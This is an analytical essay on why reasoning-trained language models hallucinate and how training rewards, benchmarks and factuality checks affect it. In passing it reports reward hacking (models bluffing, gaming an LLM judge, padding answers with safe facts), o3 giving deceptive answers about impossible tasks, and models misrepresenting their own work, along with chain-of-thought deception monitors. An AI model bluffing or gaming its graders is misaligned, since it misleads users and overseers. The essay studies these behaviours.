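GRPO scores each response against its group, so the effect also depends on the other responses. Suppose a model answers a hard question sixteen times, guessing correctly twice, guessing wrongly ten times and admitting four times that it doesn't know. Without a penalty for wrong guesses, the correct guesses get an advantage of +2.65 and everything else gets −0.38. The twelve guesses average +0.13, so training makes guessing more common and abstaining less common. With a penalty of 1, the wrong guesses get −0.71 and the admissions get +0.71. The guesses now average −0.24, so training favours abstaining.

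The penalty also makes no difference if none of the sixteen responses abstains, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group, and a group scored 1 and −1 ends up with the same advantages as one scored 1 and 0. A model has to abstain occasionally before any reward can make it abstain more often. This may be why the smallest model that Song and colleagues trained needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse.

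When wrong answers are not penalized, training encourages guessing only on questions where guesses sometimes succeed, because a group of answers that all score 0 teaches the model nothing. To guess on questions that nobody could answer, the model has to carry the habit over, as Song and colleagues' models did.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess right on a tenth of the others. The one that abstains when it doesn't know scores 60. The one that always guesses scores 64 and ranks higher, despite giving 36 false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science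 questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs.

Ravikumar separates two ways such scoring can affect a model. A benchmark can influence which models developers release, and it can also supply the training reward. GSM8K has done both, since Yin and colleagues used it as training data. One possible remedy, changing how a public benchmark scores abstention, therefore alters a model's training only if developers also train on that benchmark.

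Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a confidence target, such as 50%, 75% or 90%, and the matching penalty for errors. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) Whatever the target, a model would then score best by answering only when its confidence exceeded it. They want established benchmarks to adopt this, because adding a separate hallucination test would not stop all the other tests from rewarding guesses.

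Their argument applies beyond verifiers, because a language model or a person marking essays could also reward bluffing. They note that under one rubric with a ten-point scale, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. The fault lies in the scoring rule, and a program that compares answers with a key can recognise "I don't know" as easily as a number.

So the reward for guessing is a design choice. Reinforcement learning methods that penalise errors and allow abstention already exist, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes, and *CalibraRL* (2026) describes one in which a wrong answer never scores above −1. But a verifier can't determine how large the penalty should be. A program that matches strings marks a false drug dose and a false quiz answer as equally wrong, so someone has to decide how much worse the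 false dose is. A single penalty also sets the same risk tolerance for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that an earlier attempt to train a model to follow different confidence targets on request failed to produce distinct behaviour.

*SAVOR* (2026) examined a related loss, in calibration, among models that answer questions about images. It found that standard reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but also more overconfident. The full method adds a reward for stating confidence accurately. Removing that reward left accuracy largely unchanged, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 0.085 to 0.268. This is what the default reading predicts, and a defender of the strict reading would have to explain why the added reward improved calibration with so little effect on accuracy. However, this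 evidence comes from one method on one kind of task.

A 2024 proof by Bastounis and colleagues, as Ravikumar describes it, doesn't clearly support the strict reading, because it applies to systems regardless of how they were built. It covers any system that always answers and reasons consistently, meaning that it gives correct answers to every rewording of a question it can answer. Such a system must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. The way to avoid this is to compute when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar also doesn't claim that current language models meet the theorem's definition of consistency.

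It is still unclear how much hallucination comes from the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues name two contributing causes: a model may be unable to retrieve a fact, and it gains nothing by admitting this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they did not separate the two experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different. If the incentive mattered little, changing the reward would do less good than teaching the model more facts.

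### Credit for invented steps

Penalising wrong final answers does not discourage false statements in the reasoning behind a right answer, which get the same credit as the sound steps. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields only one number. A person would review their solution and decide which parts had gone well.

The usual defence that such errors cancel out on average, which Wen and colleagues' analysis implies, holds much better for general habits of reasoning than for individual facts. Habits recur in both passing and failing responses, so errors in how they are rewarded can cancel. A particular false statement, for example that a certain treaty was signed in 1846, may appear in only one response in the whole run. If that response passes, training makes the statement more likely and nothing later cancels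 the change.

Developers could score each step instead of only the final answer, but Karpathy told Patel that this is difficult because, while comparing an answer with a key is trivial, there is no obvious way to assign partial credit automatically. Laboratories have tried using a language model as the judge. In one case he described, the training reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text. Developers can add each such example to the judge's training data, but the model can then find another kind of bad solution that the judge scores highly.

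### Errors that the model memorises

Atmakuru and Goyal, both at Cornell University, tested whether giving models credit for false statements has a lasting effect. Their six models came from the Qwen and Olmo families and ranged from about 4 to 30 billion parameters, apart from OLMoE, a smaller model that uses only about a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. The facts in TriviaQA, one of two question sets, were probably in the models' pretraining data, so training on it started from the developers' finished, released models. The other set, QuALITY, asks about particular articles and short books. For this set they started from base models, trained them on the texts, fine-tuned them and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward in both cases depended only on the final answer.

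For each training question that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the researchers picked one correct response at random. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted a false statement from the response's reasoning, checked it against the source text or web pages, and turned it into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood and three plausible alternatives as options. For instance, if a model had written that Mount Everest is in Arizona before correcting itself, the question would be where Mount Everest is, with Arizona as an option.

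They put these questions to eight versions of each model saved at equal intervals during training, and to the starting version. The memorisation score is

average recall after the training step − recall just before it

where recall means how often a model picks the falsehood. The control group consisted of falsehoods from 1,000 questions that the models never trained on, which therefore earned no reward.

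| | Falsehoods from rewarded responses | Falsehoods from unrewarded responses |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
| TriviaQA | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |
| Average | +4.83 points | +0.17 points |

The increase appeared in all six models on both sets of questions, and a second pass of training did not erase it. The researchers also measured how likely the models were to produce the false statements without options to choose from. This probability rose sharply after the relevant training step and stayed higher, while the control group showed no comparable rise.

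In the TriviaQA runs, the models memorised falsehoods that they went on to retract about as strongly as those they never corrected, with scores that differed by 0.08 points on average. The algorithm had raised the probability of the false sentence and the correction together, and a later question about the fact could lead the model to repeat the false sentence without the correction.

Memorisation tended to be stronger on harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this follows from how the algorithm scores responses within a group, and the arithmetic supports this. In a group of sixteen responses, as in DeepSeek's training, a single correct response gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of fifteen correct ones gets only +0.26. Any falsehood in the single correct response is therefore reinforced fifteen times as strongly as it would be in one of the fifteen. The extra weight is useful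 in mathematics, where a rare success may contain a method worth learning, but a factual question usually has no method to learn.

The abstention test replaced one wrong option with "none of the above", which was the right choice. After the reward reinforced a falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The largest drop was from 41.6% to 24.0%, in the biggest Qwen model on QuALITY. The control group showed no consistent change, so the loss seems to come from the specific falsehoods that training reinforced.

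There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. A rise of about five points is small, and the researchers say that choosing a false option in a test doesn't mean a model would state it unprompted in conversation. The average covers only falsehoods from correct responses, and training also makes whatever appears in failed responses less likely, so the figure is not the net change in how many falsehoods a model believes. The models' answers to new questions also improved over two passes of the same training, by 3.2% on TriviaQA and 8.9% on QuALITY. But between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so even a small effect on each could add up.

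This mechanism is the best support for the strict reading, because the obvious repair interferes with the training itself. A developer could check every sentence of the reasoning and penalise the false ones, which would give the neglected skill its own reward signal, as the default reading recommends. Atmakuru and Goyal object that checking long chains of thought is resource-intensive, and that it is unclear how to treat a claim the model later retracts. Proposing ideas that might be wrong is also part of what makes reasoning training work. A penalty for every false statement could discourage the model from doing this, and it might reason less well as a result.

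The conflict is much weaker for factual questions. Exploring wrong answers doesn't help a model recall a fact, so developers could train it to answer such questions briefly, or leave them out of reinforcement learning, without giving up much. Mathematics is harder to deal with because false starts are useful there. Atmakuru and Goyal trained only on factual questions, so they didn't test whether a model also memorises the false lemmas it tries and abandons on the way to a correct proof or sum.

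## Do newer reasoning models hallucinate less?

Newer reasoning models hallucinate less on most published tests, but the size of the improvement depends on what each test counts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which replaced o3 in August 2025, hallucinated much less on open-ended prompts but only slightly less on short questions it had to answer from memory. OpenAI's later models mostly improved further, with at least two regressions. Independent evidence suggests that newer models can recall more facts, but that how readily they decline to answer varies widely between developers.

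### What OpenAI counted for GPT-5

GPT-5 is a system of several models, including the fast gpt-5-main, which replaced the non-reasoning GPT-4o, and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares each model with its predecessor.

The best-known result comes from OpenAI, which tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grader with web access then checked each response for major and minor factual errors. The share of claims containing any error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses containing at least one major error was 78% smaller. For gpt-5-main, the reductions relative to GPT-4o were 26% and 44%.

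The share of responses that contain an error depends on how many claims each response makes. If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 10% of its ten-claim responses and 18% of its twenty-claim responses contain an error. A model can therefore lower this share by writing less, without becoming more accurate. It can also lower the share of its claims that are wrong by adding safe, obvious ones.

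To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The disagreement still makes the absolute rates uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader judged both, and it would have had to treat them very differently to produce a 65% gap.

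The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, when the models had no web access. The table shows the results per hundred questions, and its last column is the remainder, assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
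| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |

Almost all of gpt-5-thinking's six-point gain over o3 came from abstaining on about 5% of questions. The gain is also not much larger than the change in o3's own hallucination rate, which OpenAI reported as 51% in its April system card and 46% in its August one. OpenAI explained that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may vary slightly.

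The small model changed far more. It got two fewer questions right per hundred than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it abstained on roughly half the questions. When it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer a third of the time instead of abstaining, so it recovered much of the ability to abstain but not all of it.

OpenAI also tested whether the models admitted when they could not do a task. When it removed the images from questions about scientific charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. When a browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. On Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on situations like the missing images and broken tools, so the modest gain on AbstentionBench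 is probably a better guide to abstention in general.

### Back to the level of GPT-4o

OpenAI also tested long answers using two public sets of prompts. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about specific objects, such as people or places, or about broad concepts, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. An instance of o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and other instances of o3, with a browsing tool, marked them true, false or unsure. This arrangement favours o3 if a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself.

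The chart for the condition without browsing covers seven models, and which figures belong to which model has to be inferred. OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, and only one pair of series fits that. It also says the GPT-5 reasoning models did significantly better than o4-mini, so the series with the highest rate on biographies must be o4-mini's. On the most natural reading of the legend, GPT-4o's rates are those in this table, which gives the percentage of claims that were false.

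| Model | Web browsing | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-main | Off | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model, made false claims far less often than o3 did. On LongFact, gpt-5-thinking only returned to GPT-4o's level, and on biographies it did somewhat better. Most of the "five times fewer errors" therefore reversed o3's increase in errors over GPT-4o. Even if a different series in OpenAI's chart is GPT-4o's, the conclusion barely changes, because none of the other candidates has a rate above 7.8% on biographies.

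This is among the clearest signs that the regression was real and reversible. It doesn't show that reasoning training caused the regression, since o3 and GPT-4o differ in many ways. The rate of false claims also depends on which details a model includes. If o3 put more obscure details into its biographies, its rate would rise even if its factual knowledge matched GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, where the question determines what the model has to recall, GPT-4o gave more wrong answers than o3.

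Browsing helped o3 most on topics where its error rate was highest. According to OpenAI's chart for the browsing condition, the rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies, but only from 5.9% to 4.5% on concepts. A developer who reports only results with browsing will therefore hide many of the errors a model makes from memory.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

The next release was worse. Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives results for the reasoning versions of three successive models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

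| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 made false claims roughly a third more often than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 made them less often than GPT-5, but on these figures about one in seventeen of its responses still contained a major error.

The next claims come from different tests, so their percentages can't be multiplied together to get a total decline. AI Tools Verified (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This figure is weak evidence about the GPT-5.5 reasoning model.

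OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that it chose these cases because models tend to hallucinate on them, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

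The choice of cases also affects the comparison between models. If a tester keeps only the questions that one model got wrong, a second, equally accurate model that makes different mistakes will look better on them. The test is therefore biased in Astra's favour if some of the flagged conversations came from Sol. Of the two measures, the measure of repeated errors is more susceptible to this bias, since any new model is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

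The press also reported a fall from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) presents simply as the hallucination rate. The figures come from a row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" in the alignment table of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities in what it calls a capability-hallucination evaluation. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, both results probably come from the same test. If so, the figures measure false claims the models make about their own abilities, not about the world, and they do not come from the user-flagged conversations.

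Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests of this kind. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often. These improvements are useful, but they concern the model's reports about its own work. OpenAI can check those reports against a record of what the model did, whereas a false date in a biography is harder to catch.

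The Next Web notes that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced any of the launch figures when the model came out. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several benchmark results in the announcement after publishing it.

The second step backwards came in October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Shorter answers normally leave less room for error, so the accuracy of individual claims probably fell. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart.

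Luna's case shows that progress has not always been steady. An update aimed at something else can make a model somewhat less factually accurate, even while the developer's models are improving overall.

### A test that penalises guessing

In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an independent test of what models know without looking anything up. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the test's 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. An agent built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

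Artificial Analysis sorts each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and reports three figures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model got right. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, and it can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is

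(100 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It missed 61 questions in a hundred, and 81% of those, about 49, were wrong answers. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it missed 43 questions in a hundred and gave about 37 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate was five points higher than GPT-5's, but it gave about twelve fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

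GPT-5.5's gain on this test came from knowing more than GPT-5, which gave it fewer occasions to make something up. When it didn't know the answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to answer anyway, and it left only about 6% of questions without a full attempt, compared with GPT-5's 12%. The comparison is slightly loose because the reasoning settings differ.

Applying the same formula to OpenAI's own SimpleQA figures raises o3's hallucination rate from 46% to 100% and gpt-5-thinking's from 40% to 89%, and gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A headline "hallucination rate" without its denominator can therefore be off by a factor of two for the same answers.

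When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Anthropic's models also had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 26% or 28% (the launch post gives both), and the rates of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were over three times as high. By the following spring, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a net score of 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model but came third with 20 because it guessed so often.

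Hallucination rates varied widely among models available at the same time. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, lists rates from June 2026 that include 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That range would be hard to explain if reasoning training always produced a strong tendency to guess. The post attributes the differences to the volume of factual training data, but its evidence is a comparison of two models on one programming question.

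### The standings in version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, without the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' net scores, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse. The hallucination rate should have changed less, because it ignores correct answers and models mostly got the easy questions right.

The table compares four models per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the figures for each model. The rest are calculated from the formulas above, so they are approximate. The last column is the share of full answers that were right.

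| Model and setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score | Reliability of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 93% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version and Carbon had the highest net score. Fable answered nine more questions correctly than Carbon but gave over four times as many wrong answers. Which one is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and adds one for each right answer.

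Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon is remarkably good at abstaining, but this rate doesn't mean that 96% of its responses were correct. Its net score can be at most 46, because it is not among the three highest-scoring models and the third of those scored 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that puts its accuracy below about 49%. Argon gave at most four or five wrong answers per hundred questions, but it also failed to give a full, correct answer to more than half of them. Fable 5.1 got at least nineteen more right.

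The press has confused these measures too. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, but Argon's rate is lower, and Carbon leads only in net score. The article also cites a score of 54 on a scale up to 100 as a sign that the best models are far from reliable. But most of Carbon's shortfall comes from questions it did not fully answer, and when it did answer, it was right about 93% of the time.

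For Google, the change since 2025 is too large for the new questions to explain. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to get a question right, it gave a wrong answer roughly four-fifths of the time or more, while Argon did so one time in twenty-five. Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' net scores on its published and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so memorising the public questions is unlikely to account for the gains. Developers could still have trained their models on similar questions.

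### Thinking time, and answers that are in the prompt

The tests so far mostly cover facts that a model has to recall or look up. *HalluWorld* instead puts all the relevant evidence in the prompt and counts a response as a hallucination if it contradicts the state of a world that a program tracks. In its gridworld, a simple game on a map of squares, more thinking time hardly changed the overall hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

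In the benchmark's other two settings, by contrast, models hallucinated less with reasoning. On questions about chess positions, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 48.3% of the time with reasoning off and 0.3% with it on. On questions about long computer terminal logs, its rate fell from 13.6% to 5.9% at medium reasoning, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20.8% to 13.8% at maximum reasoning. Many of the chess errors are probably miscalculations rather than invented facts, and reasoning gives a model room to work out which pieces a move leaves undefended.

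The table below shows rates for models of different generations on the terminal questions. The last column covers questions where the correct response is that the log doesn't contain enough information to answer.

| Model | All questions | Questions the log can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 47.1% |
| o3 | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 23.1% |

GPT-5.5 hallucinated a little over half as often as o3 overall, but the two were equally bad at recognising unanswerable questions. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 on every other kind of terminal question but made little difference on unanswerable ones, where its accuracy was 80.8% with reasoning off and between 76.9% and 84.3% with it on. These differences are only a few questions out of about a hundred, so they could be noise. Still, this is a second independent test in which GPT-5.5 improved on an earlier OpenAI reasoning model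 without getting better at abstaining.

GPT-4o did poorly here, though it did well on long answers from memory. Reasoning models, including o3, have a large advantage when they are given the evidence, and o3 was weak on claims it had to supply itself. The advantage is somewhat exaggerated, because the reasoning models were allowed up to 16,384 output tokens on the terminal questions and the other models only 256.

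### Everyday use

Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, have become rare. Researchers took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it reused published prompts that developers could have seen and trained against.

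Better models have not yet reduced the number of fabricated references in scientific papers. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, pointed out that the number has increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation. The errors were mostly outdated facts or faulty calculations. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Some models gave the correct year of England's last major football trophy on some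 days and the wrong one on others.

One of Gemini's mistakes came from misusing real figures rather than inventing them. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction was correct, but the result included arrivals on 1 August. A grader that checked only whether the source figures were genuine would have passed the answer.

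The chatbots gave wrong and outdated answers in the same confident tone as correct ones, which Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, called the real problem. Full Fact's test is small, and it examines consumer products with their search tools and instructions, so it can't rank the underlying models. But people using these products face the problem that AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is meant to measure, where the model lacks the right answer and its reply doesn't show it.

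## What brought hallucination down, and what does that show?

OpenAI made at least three changes for GPT-5 that could have reduced hallucination. It trained the model to search the web more effectively and to make fewer factual errors from memory, and it rewarded the model for admitting that a task was impossible. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. Researchers have run such experiments on much smaller models, where most of the improvement came from rewarding the truth of individual claims or the decision not to answer, both of which the usual recipe ignores. This is good evidence against the strict reading for factual accuracy, but much weaker evidence about skills that nobody has found a way to score.

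### What OpenAI changed for GPT-5

ChatGPT can browse the web by default, but many programs that developers build on OpenAI's models don't use browsing. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 both to find current information online and to hallucinate less without browsing. Better browsing can't explain the whole improvement, since gpt-5-thinking also made far fewer false claims than o3 when both had browsing off.

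OpenAI gives the most detail about the impossible tasks, which it built around situations where earlier reasoning models had often deceived users. Some were coding tasks that were too large to finish or had an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool or deleted something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It attributes the original problem to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to bluff because an attempt that fools an imperfect grader still earns a high reward.

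Deception fell sharply on tests that resembled this training. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 90% less often when images were missing (9% against 87%), 82% less often when a browsing tool was broken, and 64% less often on coding tasks with an obstacle (17% against 47%). On AbstentionBench, which came from outside researchers and was further from the training, abstention rose from 44% to 53%, cutting failures by only 16%. The comparison is rough because the tests also differ in difficulty, but the pattern is what we would expect if a specific reward produced most of the gain and general honesty improved only a little.

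OpenAI also ran a monitor over the chains of thought in a large sample of realistic conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when told to cite them, though it often had no relevant source.

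OpenAI reports that it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure and used a flattery score as a reward signal, but it doesn't disclose what signal, if any, it used to reward factual claims. It also doesn't disclose how much of the training focused on facts, or whether GPT-5's pretraining differed from o3's. It published no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without these measures. The reward for admitting failure probably explains much of the fall in deception about impossible tasks, but the fall in false claims could have several causes.

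### How a factuality score goes wrong

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) at Meta published the full details of a reward for factual accuracy. They first measured the loss on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Web searches supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7), so OpenAI's suggestion that o3 hallucinated more because it made more claims doesn't explain R1's result. This adds to the evidence that R1 became less reliable in some ways even though its short-answer recall improved.

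To score long answers, Chen and colleagues used a checker called VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine finds evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of supported claims is the answer's precision. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

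Precision makes a poor reward by itself. A model can raise it by writing less, since stating one correct fact is much easier than stating fifty without a mistake. It can also raise it by changing the subject. When the Meta team asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

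reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part measures precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

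Suppose that λ is 0, μ is 0.1, and the judge prefers an answer with forty claims, 32 of them supported, to an answer with ten claims, all supported. The long answer scores 32 ÷ 41, or 0.78, plus 0.1 for the judge's preference, for a total of 0.88. The short answer still scores higher, at 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. The relevance bonus is worth about ten points of precision, so it mostly decides between answers of similar accuracy.

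The Meta team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts and then applied reinforcement learning on 4,000 more, using different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over the six sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| What the reward scored | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
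|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The headline result, a 23.1-point fall in hallucination, comes from the main model, which used only two of the three parts, precision and relevance, and gave detail zero weight. Unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, a large improvement, but almost a third of the claims still lack support.

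Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in these runs, possibly because of the 1 added to T. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers, since a single correct claim scores only 0.5 while fifty correct claims out of fifty score 0.98. Answers did get shorter after the fine-tuning stage, in which they trained the model on the most precise of ten attempts at each prompt. Supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

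The main weakness is that language models did all the checking, because an earlier estimate had put the cost of human verification at four dollars per answer. Different models scored the answers in training and in the final tests, which lowers the risk that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks. The experiment also started from a model without reasoning training and taught it no mathematics. It shows that reinforcement learning with long chains of thought can reduce hallucination, but not that it can do so while a model is also learning to solve equations.

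### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Li and Ng did train both at once. They combined 8,000 mathematics problems with 2,000 multi-step factual questions, each with matching Wikipedia passages. Their method, FSPO, uses a small model to decide whether the passages support, contradict or are irrelevant to each sentence of the reasoning. If a response reaches the right answer but contains a sentence that the passages contradict, ordinary training would make that sentence more likely. FSPO reverses the sign of the sentence's advantage, so training makes it less likely. It makes the opposite correction for a supported sentence in a response that reaches a wrong answer.

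All three trained models improved on every hallucination and mathematics test. The Qwen2.5-7B base model rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning how to do the task at all, since 48% is about chance on a test with two options. But on both tests the method also beat standard GRPO trained on the same mixture of problems, so the extra factual signal seems to have helped.

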